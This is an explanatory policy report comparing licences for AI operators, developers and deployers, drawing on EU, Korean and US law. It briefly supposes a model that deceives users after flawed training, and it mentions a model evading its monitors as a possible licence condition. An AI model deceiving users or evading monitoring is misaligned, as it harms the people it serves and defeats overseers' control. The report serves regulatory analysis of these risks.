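# Licensing the Companies That Run AI Models Instead of Those That Build Them

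## The companies behind an AI service, and what a licence does

An operator licence for artificial intelligence is a permission a company would need to run a powerful AI model for other people. For governments that want some control over such models, the more obvious companies to license are the one that trains the model and the business that uses it. The operator stands between them. Its computers hold the model and produce the answers. It is often, but not always, the company that trained the model.

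AI licensing in general has been debated since May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed it to the US Senate. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) surveys the US proposals of that period, most of which would have required a company to obtain a licence before deploying a model above some level of risk. The idea has had opponents from the start. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called it impractical and anticompetitive, and preferred a dedicated regulator that would enforce technical and behavioural standards. The present US administration also opposes it. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to share their models voluntarily with federal evaluators and, as *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) points out, says that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

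Full proposals to license only operators appear to be rare. The closest one in the survey by Guha and colleagues is a Microsoft blueprint for licensing both large models and the data centres that host them. Most information about operator licences therefore comes from existing permit systems that take other forms, partial proposals, and technical studies of what an operator can see.

### One request and five companies

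Suppose a customer asks the chat assistant on a pharmacy's website whether two medicines are safe to take together. Five companies may have contributed to the answer.

Company A, the developer, trained the model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model produces useful text. These learned numbers, called weights, are for practical purposes the model itself, because anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it. A published the weights for anyone to download, which makes this an open-weight model. Company B downloaded them and trained them further on medical texts, which is called fine-tuning. This produced new weights, so B is also a developer, of the altered model. Company C, the operator, put B's weights on servers and sells access to them. C's work is inference, which means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. C rents the chips from company D, the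 compute provider, which need not know which model runs on them. The pharmacy, E, is the deployer because it built C's service into its own product.

When the customer presses enter, E's software puts a system prompt in front of the question and sends both to C. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the customer does not see, for instance to send emergencies to a doctor. C may add its own instructions and filter the text for forbidden subjects before feeding it to the model. It may then filter the answer, write a log entry and send the result back. Everything that C adds around the weights makes up the serving stack. This includes the software that spreads the work over many chips, any tools the model can call, and often compression of the weights to save memory, which can slightly change the model's behaviour. So two operators with the same file from B can sell noticeably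 different services.

The table shows what each company can usually see and change. A contract can change this, for example when an operator promises its customers that it will keep no logs.

| Company | Weights | System prompt | Filters and logs | Customer identity | Final use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Made them; cannot recall released copies | Does not see it | None on other companies' machines | Unknown | Unknown |
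| B, developer of the fine-tuned model | Changes its own copy before passing it on | Does not see it | None after the handover | Knows C, if they have a contract | Knows only what it designed the model for |
| C, operator | Holds, runs and can replace them | Receives E's; can add to it | Controls both | Knows E as an account, seldom E's users | Guesses from the traffic, or relies on what E declares |
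| D, compute provider | Has them on its machines, normally without looking | Normally does not see it | Has billing and usage records; can cut off C altogether | Knows C | Unknown |
| E, deployer | No access | Writes it | Can add its own around the product | Knows its users as far as they identify themselves | Knows it |

A has the least control over a model after release. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) observed that developers of open models "have limited ability to restrict the use of their models" by people who mean harm. Such people can also easily remove the safety training. A can attach terms of use to the download. The industry calls these terms a licence too, but they are a private contract rather than government permission. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society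 groups, doubts that such terms are effective, because copies spread beyond the developer's reach and usually only the rights holder can enforce the terms.

C is better placed. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), which mapped this chain after a workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub, noted that a hosting service that runs inference may be able to monitor usage much as an application developer can. C can also watermark text, which A cannot. A watermark is a hidden pattern that marks a passage as machine-made, and according to the Partnership on AI guidance, nobody in 2024 could build one into a language model's weights. A company that runs inference can add the pattern while the model generates text. The guidance also says that the text watermarks of the time were not robust, and that users of an open model can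 avoid them by running the weights elsewhere. Users can avoid most of what C might do in the same way, and this is the most serious limit on any licence for operators.

Still, C may not know who is asking or what will follow from the answer, even though it has the text of the customer's question. E knows both but cannot change the model. Srikumar and colleagues describe how companies could divide the work of preventing sexual images of real people made without their consent. The developer can screen its training data, and both the developer and the fine-tuner can build in content filters. A hosting service can enforce its rules against models tailored to produce such images, and the application developer can add detection and a way for users to complain. They also cite studies in which no one in such a long chain took responsibility.

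D has almost no part in this division. Srikumar and colleagues include compute providers in their map, but their grid of fifteen safeguards assigns tasks only to model providers, adapters, hosts and application developers. D may have little to offer beyond cutting off computing power because, as Koonin notes, training a large model on a rented cluster looks from outside just like running a weather forecast. He was writing about training, and D does have a contract and a bill to go by, but it is no better able to judge the content of what C serves.

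A drafter faces two complications. First, "hosting" can mean sharing model files or letting people run models. On the map by Srikumar and colleagues, GitHub does the former, Civitai the latter, and Hugging Face both. A site that only stores weights for download is not an operator in the sense used here, since it produces no answers. Second, one company can occupy several links. With a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, A, B and C are often a single firm, which may also own the chips and sell the finished product. A licence for developers and a licence for operators would then apply to the same firm. They would apply to different firms where weights are open, or where one company runs a model that another has trained.

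### "Operator" in other texts

Statutes give the word "operator" other meanings. In the European Union's AI Act, an operator is "a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor", according to *Article 3* on the European Commission's site. This broad definition covers A and E, but it covers C only if C fits one of the six descriptions, and serving a model is not in itself one of them. A company with more than one role must meet the duties of each, as *Recital 83* of the Act explains. Amendments in 2026 did not change the definition, which has the same wording in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a reproduction of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026.

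South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates the "AI business operator". According to Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, this means any entity in business related to the AI industry, and the law divides these entities into those that develop AI and those that use it to provide products or services. A company that significantly changes a model counts as a developer, so B probably would. English versions use different names for the second group. Eichen uses "AI-using business operator", Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) uses "AI utilization business operators", and a translation from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, uses "AI deployer". "AI deployer" is the easiest to read but also the most likely to mislead, because Cooley warns that the Korean categories do not correspond to the European "provider" and "deployer".

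Some laboratories use "operator" to mean a business customer. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, defines operators as the companies and individuals who access Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, typically to build products. They usually write the system prompt, and they accept responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. In this report they are deployers, and Anthropic is both developer and operator because it trains Claude and serves it.

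### What a licence adds

An activity that requires a licence is unlawful until an authority permits it, whereas most business is lawful unless a rule forbids it. The holder must meet the licence's conditions for as long as it lasts, and the authority can suspend or revoke it. Governments also have several milder instruments, and many plans called licensing are actually one of these.

Under a duty of notification, a company tells the authority what it is doing and carries on. Korea's rules for developers of the largest models work this way. Eichen reports that these developers must send the ministry their safety documentation within three months of determining that a model meets the law's criteria. The service can run before the ministry replies.

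Registration normally comes before the activity. Guha and colleagues say its main purpose is to let the government know who is doing what. For example, someone who agrees to act for a foreign principal in the United States must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and may not start the covered work before registering. Registration depends on enforcement to be effective. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must record their results in a federal database, and a study of a sample of trials found almost 55% in breach, yet officials were reluctant to impose penalties. The term "registration" can also mislead. Under American law, pesticides are "registered", but the Environmental Protection Agency first weighs the product's costs and benefits, so the procedure is effectively a licence.

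Certification is a finding that a person or product meets a standard. The EU's AI Act uses a form of certification for high-risk systems, the conformity assessment, after which the provider puts the CE mark on the product. If the law makes a certificate a condition of sale, it differs little from a licence, but a certificate alone gives no authority power over the company's later conduct. Guha and colleagues make the same distinction for occupations, where a certificate attests to skill or education and a licence may also require background checks, a test of character and continuing training.

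Under liability after the fact, a company can start without paperwork, and pays if it breaks a rule or does harm. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, places two state laws on leading developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, in this category. It notes that they require disclosures and the like, but are enforced after the event and give nobody the power to block a release. Liability after the fact may well be enough for harms that a court can price and a company can pay for, but the case for a licence rests on harms for which a fine would come too late.

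Some licences require applicants to meet a checklist, such as the safety course and clean criminal record that some American states require of gun owners. For others, such as export licences, the authority decides case by case. All licences need officials who can set criteria, judge applications, monitor licence holders and revoke licences when necessary. Licensing can also be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 2.8 years to review a drug application between 1986 and 1992, and Guha and colleagues doubt that its methods and timelines would suit the most advanced AI models.

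### Licensing a company or approving a model

An authority can license a company after judging whether its people, systems and record are fit for a kind of work, or it can approve a product, as the FDA does with a vaccine. AI proposals mix the two. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required the dominant platforms to hold a licence to operate and their executives to certify compliance every year. The framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would also license companies, but each would have to supply information about the particular models it planned to deploy.

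Updates complicate model approval. Guha and colleagues ask when a change is substantial enough that the developer must apply again, and they have no general answer. The FDA has begun to accept plans that describe future changes to a medical device, so that the first approval covers them, but the plans do not cover a new setting or patient population. A general-purpose model is even harder to approve, because nobody can list its uses beforehand and the authority has no fixed task to test it against.

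For operators the difficulty would be worse, since C can change a filter, a system prompt or the compression of the weights any day. An authority that had to approve every combination would have time for little else. A company licence avoids this but leaves more to the company's own judgement about each model. The operator licence examined here is a company licence with continuing conditions. A company must hold it before serving any covered model, meaning a model capable enough that the rule in question requires a licence to serve it. The conditions may still require tests of a particular model, but the right to serve, which the authority grants and can take away, belongs to the company.

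Koonin divides AI regulation into rules on use, which he thinks are workable, and rules on development, which he thinks no single country can make effective worldwide. C's business does not fit neatly into either category. A legislature that has decided to require a licence must therefore choose who should hold it: the developer that shaped the model, the operator that runs it, the deployer that knows what it is for, or some combination of them. This choice determines whose conduct the authority can place conditions on and whose service it can stop. Whether the operator is the right choice depends on how much of the danger passes through its servers and how much of that danger it can recognise.

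## Choosing whom to license: the arguments

Most people who have called for AI licences wanted to license developers. Their opponents would mostly leave development alone and regulate what people do with the models. Anyone who wants to license only operators must build the case from premises that other writers used for other purposes. A government could also license both the maker and the operator, as aviation authorities do.

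A useful test for all of these options is whether the licence holder controls whatever causes the harm. If not, the licence risks what Guha and colleagues call "regulatory mismatch", where people can obey a rule without much reducing the harm that prompted it. Their example is the fear that chatbots will help amateurs make biological weapons, which led to calls for licensing or banning large language models. They found much the same pointers on Wikipedia that a well-publicised student exercise had obtained from chatbots, and they suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials might do more good. Their comparison concerns the models of 2023 and is weak evidence of what current ones add, but the test still applies.

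### Licensing developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, makes the fullest early argument for licensing developers. The argument has three premises. First, dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release. Second, once a model is in wide use, it is hard to prevent people from doing harm with it. Third, models spread quickly. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week. If all this is true, the best time to act is before the model leaves the developer, when the developer is the only company to license.

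The white paper discusses two licences. A developer would need a deployment licence before releasing a new frontier model widely, and would keep the licence only while meeting safety standards. A development licence would apply earlier, and might require the developer to protect the weights from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

Anderljung and colleagues doubted that a deployment licence would be enough alone, and their reasons also count against an operator licence. Thieves can take a model before it is deployed. Developers use new models internally and try them on small groups, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some developers may never release a model and may sell only what it produces, such as inventions. A regulator that sees a model only at release also learns about the technology late. There are precedents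 for stepping in earlier. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

The authors would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, and in 2023 they thought it might be excessive for the models of the day. Regulators would still need a way to decide which models are risky enough. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how poorly the usual test, a threshold for the amount of computing used in training, now works. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model almost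 certainly fell below the threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A regulator can revise the number, but it must also decide what to count, including whether to count lost work twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these questions by regulating the company. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models and are easier for legislators to track. Some risks, such as algorithm theft or sabotage by staff, also have little to do with any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure of internal process can make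 a safe product dangerous overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose pills do not change after shipping. A covered company could report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or deploys. Nobody would then have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, a difficulty that Guha and colleagues could not resolve for model approvals.

Their proposal is about which companies to regulate, and they take no position on whether those companies should need a licence. The options they list range from disclosure rules to supervision like that of nuclear power stations. One objection is that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts and bank regulators have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.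 They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to companies well behind the frontier. They argue that frontier firms would still need supervision in that case, but admit they have no "very good answer" for the other companies.

In the pharmacy example, Company C, which serves a fine-tuned open-weight model to the pharmacy, may spend almost nothing on research, so the spending test would miss it however many people it serves. The test would probably also miss B, the fine-tuner. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the main premise of the case for licensing operators, that safety is often a property of the system around a model more than of the model itself. They still choose developers because they expect the frontier companies to build and control the most widely used systems themselves. If they are right, a licence for those companies already covers the most important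 operators, unless a large share of risky use moves to independent hosts of open-weight models.

### Regulating use

Perault (2025) wrote *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a stake in the outcome. He argues from the history of technology law. Nobody regulated the basic protocols of the internet, but people who used a website or an email to break the law were liable for it. Someone who attacks another person with a hammer goes to prison, but the law doesn't regulate how hammers are made. Similarly, fraud and discrimination are already illegal whether or not the culprit used AI. He thinks prosecutors may need training and money.

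Howard (2023), who has no such fund behind him, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in direct reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that a general-purpose tool cannot be made incapable of harm, any more than a pen can, and that a model only turns some numbers into other numbers, so it does nothing in the world until someone connects it to something. He concludes that development cannot itself be harmful and that responsibility lies with whoever puts the model to use. In a later statement quoted by Willison (2024), he names health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure as the areas to regulate.

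Neither writer wants a licence in the sense used here. Howard comes closest, since he would make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure and would require safety checks before some connections. A legislature could turn this into a licence for deployers in dangerous fields. Such a licence would do well on the mismatch test for ordinary harms, because the deployer is the company that knows what the model is for.

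Licensing the companies that run models would do much worse with faults in the models themselves. Jeremie Harris, who advises governments on AI risk, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some risks come "irreducibly" from the model, and that nobody can list all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that any tendency a model has to deceive will have formed in training, and that the people using the model can seldom detect it. Those users may be the ones deceived, and it makes little sense to hold a business responsible for preventing a model from defrauding it.

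Rules on use can also be the most burdensome, because there are so many users. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a material effect on someone's access to jobs, insurance and similar things. Read literally, the bill might have required an employer to do an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A licence confined to hospitals and power grids would avoid that excess, but it would not cover most uses.

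Howard would address catastrophic risk by protecting the targets. For example, if a DNA printer could help someone make a pathogen, he would secure the printer. He concedes that this would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than controlling the world's computers. This is a good reply when an attack requires scarce equipment. It helps less against a model that misbehaves inside an ordinary office program, or against a fraudster, who needs no special equipment and will not apply for a deployer's licence.

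The word "use" is also ambiguous. Howard means making a model part of a working system, as the pharmacy does. C's service may not count as use under that definition, although the pharmacy would have no answers to show without it.

### Licensing operators

None of the writers above proposes licensing operators alone. Their arguments nevertheless supply most of a case for it, which rests on four premises:

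1. How dangerous a model is depends partly on choices that someone makes after training.
2. The operator makes many of these choices, can watch the results and can stop the service.
3. With open weights, the developer can do none of this after release.
4. Enough of the danger passes through operators' servers for their licences to matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is the best-known defence of the first premise. It argues that developers who test models for safety, and legislators who look for thresholds of dangerous size, wrongly assume that safety is something a model has or lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will use it for marketing or for a scam. An essay in Fortune (2026) makes the related point that nobody can certify how a system will behave with a tool that does not exist yet, and so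 recommends continuous evaluation in real use.

Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, disagreed in part. In his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), he argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right, and it is compatible with the case for licensing operators, which requires only that a good part of the risk varies from one service to another.

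Reasoning models such as o1 strengthen this premise. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the same model does better on many tasks when it has more computing power to reason. After training, whoever runs the model sets that amount, or sets the limits within which customers can choose it. So C can make A's model more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, without changing the weights.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about context, and the deployer is the company that knows it. Taken alone, their email example is a reason to regulate use. The operator knows how the service is configured and can see its traffic. C can learn nothing from a single request for a persuasive email, but it might learn a good deal from ten thousand such requests from a new account, each for an email to a different pensioner.

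The second premise holds more firmly for stopping the service than for monitoring it. If an authority suspends C's licence or orders it to withdraw a model, every customer who reaches the model through C loses it at once, without the authority having to find them. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggests that licences could also require companies to monitor what goes into and comes out of their models. But collecting the text is much easier than recognising a problem in it, and a good case for operator licences needs evidence that operators can recognise problems. Monitoring also involves what Guha and colleagues call a value conflict, here between two legitimate aims, because C cannot keep records good enough to reveal misuse and also promise its customers that it keeps none.

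The third premise is hard to dispute, since A cannot recall published weights. If someone finds a serious flaw in them, revoking A's licence may discourage future carelessness, but an order to the companies that serve the model has a more immediate effect. When weights are closed, this premise gives no reason to prefer an operator licence, because the firm that builds the model usually also runs it.

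The fourth argument is the weakest. All of Anderljung and colleagues' reasons for wanting a development licence concern dangers that arise when no operator is serving customers: theft during training, a company's use of its own model, and a model that never goes on sale. An operator licence does not directly cover any of these, or the copies that people run on their own machines or reach through a foreign host.

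Licensing operators may also put indirect pressure on developers. Smith describes a scheme in which a company needs a licence only to deploy a model, but gets it only if the model's training met certain safety and security standards. Under such a rule, an operator could serve a model only if the developer had documented its tests and protected the model's weights. A developer that wants its model on licensed servers would then have a commercial reason to comply, even if it was abroad and beyond regulators' reach. This incentive would not influence a developer that does not care who hosts its model or that wants to keep the model for itself. It would also come too late if someone had already stolen the weights.

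Howard objects that any system that lets the public reach powerful models only through a controlled service gives great power to the people inside the hosting company, who can use the full model without the service's restrictions. He was criticising developer licensing, and his objection would apply less to an operator licence that did not restrict the publication of weights. Anyone drafting such a licence would still have to consider the operator's own staff as well as its customers.

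### Licensing both the maker and the operator

Aviation authorities regulate both the company that designs an aircraft and the company that flies it. In the United States, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design of the aircraft and its components, and a production certificate to build copies of it. An airline needs its own certificate to carry passengers, and must first satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on matters such as its management, maintenance and crew training. A third company that wants to make a major change to the design needs a supplemental type certificate.

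Both sets of duties matter when something goes wrong. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the FAA ordered American airlines to stop flying the aircraft. The fault lay in Boeing's design and no airline could have corrected it, but the airlines had the planes, so the order had to go to them. Boeing then redesigned the flight-control software, and airlines had to install the changes and retrain their pilots before each aircraft flew passengers again. The FAA could ground the planes directly and also get the design repaired because both Boeing and the airlines needed its certificates.

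Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for self-driving cars in a similar way. The government authorises a vehicle if it can drive safely and lawfully without human control. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives as long as it is on the road. If the vehicle makes journeys with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must also oversee them and detect and respond to problems. One company can fill both roles. The scheme has little track record because it depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government did not plan to have it fully running until the second half of 2027.

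The parallel with AI is fairly close. A would need something like a type certificate, B a supplemental one for its fine-tuned version, and C an operator's certificate. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also treat FAA certification as a possible pattern for approving models, although they acknowledge that language models serve very different purposes from aircraft. Two other differences matter more for a drafter. Engineers agree on most of what makes an aircraft airworthy, whereas Smith judged in 2024 that tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models were at a very early stage. Boeing also still exists and can be made to fix its planes, while the developer of an open-weight model may be a foreign firm or a few volunteers who no longer work on it.

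Among AI proposals, the layered plan of ControlAI, in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, looks most like this. ControlAI, a campaign group that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, proposes three licences:

- A training licence for developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. Applicants would need plans for reducing risk, including ways to shut a system down.
- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
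- An application licence for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

The compute threshold is low. A data centre exactly at the limit would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to train one model of the size that requires a training licence. Roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023, have that capacity, so the compute licence would cover many data centres that only run models, though its stated purpose is to prevent unregulated development. A plan with several licences does not necessarily include one for the operator. In the pharmacy example, A would hold a training licence, D a compute licence, and B or E an application licence. C, the company running the model, rents its chips and may build no application, so it might need none of the three.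 Smith's own version, with separate licences for the data centre, training and deployment, has a similar gap. In his example, Microsoft holds the data centre licence and OpenAI, the developer, holds the other two.

Licensing both developers and operators costs more, and a company that develops and serves its own models would face two sets of conditions. Dividing the duties also lets an operator blame the weights while the developer blames the configuration. The British Act addresses this by making one entity responsible for the driving and another for overseeing the journey. An AI statute could do the same, for example by requiring the developer to report flaws it discovers and giving the operator a deadline to act on the report. The harder problem is that licensing developers as well as operators brings back all the difficulties of licensing developers, including setting thresholds, regulating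 foreign firms and, in the United States, complying with constitutional limits.

### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. If publishing model weights is speech, requiring a licence to publish them looks like a prior restraint. An operator licence might seem to avoid this problem because it leaves the developer free to publish.

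Mark and Scher, who are sympathetic to licensing, think the publisher's claim is weaker than it sounds. Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a government licence to export his encryption program. A federal court agreed that his code was speech, since researchers use code to explain ideas to one another. On appeal, the judges did not extend this to object code, the version that only machines read. Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code because nobody discusses a model's parameters one at a time. The algorithms for training and running models are more likely to be protected, since engineers write and read them. None of this is settled, because the Bernstein decision does not bind other courts and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

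Mark and Scher conclude, however, that a court would probably protect what a model writes as the user's speech, and that readers have their own right to receive it. They therefore treat a licence for online access to a model the same way as a licence for releasing its weights. Both would be administrative prior restraints, which courts accept if the law has clear standards, the agency decides promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal.

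So licensing a hosting service is still open to a First Amendment challenge. It avoids the argument about weights but faces the one about outputs, which is the stronger of the two on Mark and Scher's own analysis. If the authority refuses C a licence, C's customers lose access to a great deal of lawful text as well as anything dangerous.

One advantage of the operator licence is that many of its likely conditions would not depend on the content of a model's output. Rules about securing weights or reporting incidents would apply equally whether the model wrote about poetry or chemistry. Courts call such rules content-neutral and uphold them if they are substantially related to an important government interest. Courts have also allowed regulation of what software does. One appeals court upheld a requirement that sellers of software for trading advice register with the federal commodities regulator.

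A duty to block instructions for weapons would face a stricter test because it depends on content. The government would have to show that the duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard that few laws meet. Mark and Scher think national security could qualify. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to find biological weapons more persuasive than loss of control over AI, which may seem too abstract. Conditions about misaligned behaviour might be easier to defend if the law describes them as rules about conduct, such as a model evading its monitors. But a language model acts mostly by producing text, so a court could reject the distinction between conduct and speech. A drafter would be wise to put the content rules in a separate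 part of the statute, so that the rest survives if a court strikes them down.

### Three test cases

The differences between the options are clearest with an open-weight model, where A, B, C and E are separate companies. Three hypothetical failures illustrate these differences. In the first, B's fine-tuning accidentally removes the model's safeguards. In the second, A's training left the model with a tendency to deceive users in rare situations, and A missed it in testing. In the third, the model is sound, but a customer uses it to defraud people.

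Licensing both the developer and the operator covers the first two best, provided the law can reach the developer. It adds almost nothing on the third, where an authority would still depend on ordinary criminal law, rules for deployers and whatever the operator happens to notice.

| Who needs a licence | Unsafe fine-tune | Model flawed from training | Harmful use of a sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
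| Developers | Works if B needs a licence too. The spending test of Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably miss B, and A cannot intervene | Best chance of finding the flaw before release. No recall once the weights are public | Little effect, since A and B do not see the use |
| Deployers | E can test its own product and change supplier, but cannot inspect or repair the weights | E is unlikely to detect the flaw and may be its victim | Strong for known businesses in regulated fields, weak against criminals, who will not apply |
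| Operators | C can test the model before serving it and withdraw it later. Copies elsewhere keep running | C can restrict the model's tools, or withdraw it from all its customers once someone finds the flaw. No effect on theft or on A's own use | C can close the account if the traffic gives the customer away |
| Both developers and operators | B needs approval for its changes, and C may serve only approved versions | Tests before release and withdrawal afterwards, if A is within reach of the law and reports what it learns | Hardly better than licensing operators alone |

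## How laws on developers and deployers treat the companies in between

Outside China, most AI laws put their duties on the company that makes a model or the company that uses it. A company that only runs someone else's model has few duties under these laws. South Korea's law and one bill in the US Congress are partial exceptions. China requires public AI services to go through a filing system.

One case shows how the laws differ. Suppose A, a company outside Europe, the United States and Korea, trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10^26 operations, enough for the top category of every law below. C downloads the weights and sells access to the unchanged model through an API to customers in all three places, earning $80 million a year. Later, C fine-tunes the model with 3 × 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of A's total, and adds its own system prompt. C does the fine-tuning itself, so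 this version of the case has no B.

### The EU's AI Act

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models, and C's position depends on which it supplies. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks. It becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The provider of a system or model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Importers bring foreign systems into the EU, and distributors pass systems along the supply chain.

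As long as C serves the model unchanged, A is the model's provider. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. A must therefore evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents and appoint a representative in the EU. Makers of smaller open-source models are exempt from most of their duties, but A is not.

C is not the model's provider, because it neither developed nor commissioned the model. It isn't obviously a deployer either, since its customers are the ones using the model. "Importer" and "distributor" would describe C's business quite well, but the Act uses them only for systems. If C offered a chat window under its own brand, it would be the provider of a system, and would have to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI and that the output carries a machine-readable mark. If C offers only a programming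 interface, it can argue that it supplies just a model and has no role under the Act. That argument is weaker if C serves the model with tools and filters, and the Act draws no sharp line between a model and a system.

C can therefore probably serve A's model without checking whether A has met any of its obligations. The Act does require such checks from importers of high-risk systems. An importer must verify that the provider carried out the conformity assessment, prepared the documentation and appointed a representative, and must keep the system off the market if it has reason to believe the system breaks the rules. Someone drafting an operator licence could adapt these duties with little change.

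Enforcement has a similar gap. The European Commission can request that a model's provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such a request to A would not remove the copy on C's servers, and C would have no duty to act on it.

Two other rules are relevant to C's fine-tuning and system prompt. A company other than the original provider becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A system prompt alone can change a system's purpose in this way. If C's prompt turned a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, C would probably be the provider of a high-risk system, even without changing the weights.

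Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. C would need more than 10^26 operations, over 3,000 times what it used. This threshold is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training with very little computing. Renaming A's model would probably not make C its provider either, since C still would not have developed it.

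C can take on duties in two other ways. If A's terms clearly exclude the EU, then under the guidelines a company that builds the model into a system for the European market counts as the model's provider. If a customer builds C's service into a high-risk system, C and the customer must agree in writing on the information and technical access the customer needs to comply.

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The 2026 amendments postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The postponed duties include the importer's checks and the written agreement.

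### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act "impose obligations only on model developers", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework. Developers must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and usually within 15 days in California. Illinois has since approved a similar law, SB 315, which also requires outside audits.

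A has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so it meets California's computing test, although the state might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets there. C has no duties under the law before it fine-tunes the model, because it has trained nothing, and fine-tuning probably changes little. California counts the original training run and later fine-tuning together when it decides whether a model is a frontier model, so C's version is one. But the definition of a frontier developer counts only the computing that the person itself has used or intends to use, and C's share is far too small. Nobody therefore has to publish a report on the altered model. If it causes a serious incident on C's servers, C has no duty to tell the state, and A may never hear of it.

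California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered more companies. CSIS notes that it placed obligations on compute providers and auditors as well as developers. But its duties for compute providers concerned customers who might train a large model, so they would have done little about a company like C that rents chips to run one. SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York kept this requirement.

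Other state bills regulate particular uses, and many of them are modeled on Colorado's 2024 law. *AI Policy Defined*, a guide from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, explains that the law defined a deployer as a person doing business in the state who uses a high-risk system, meaning one that is a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. The law also listed technologies that do not count as high-risk, including calculators, spam filters and hosting. A 2025 Connecticut bill copied most of that list. When MultiState wrote the guide, Colorado had postponed its law to June 2026 and was negotiating to remove the heaviest duties on deployers.

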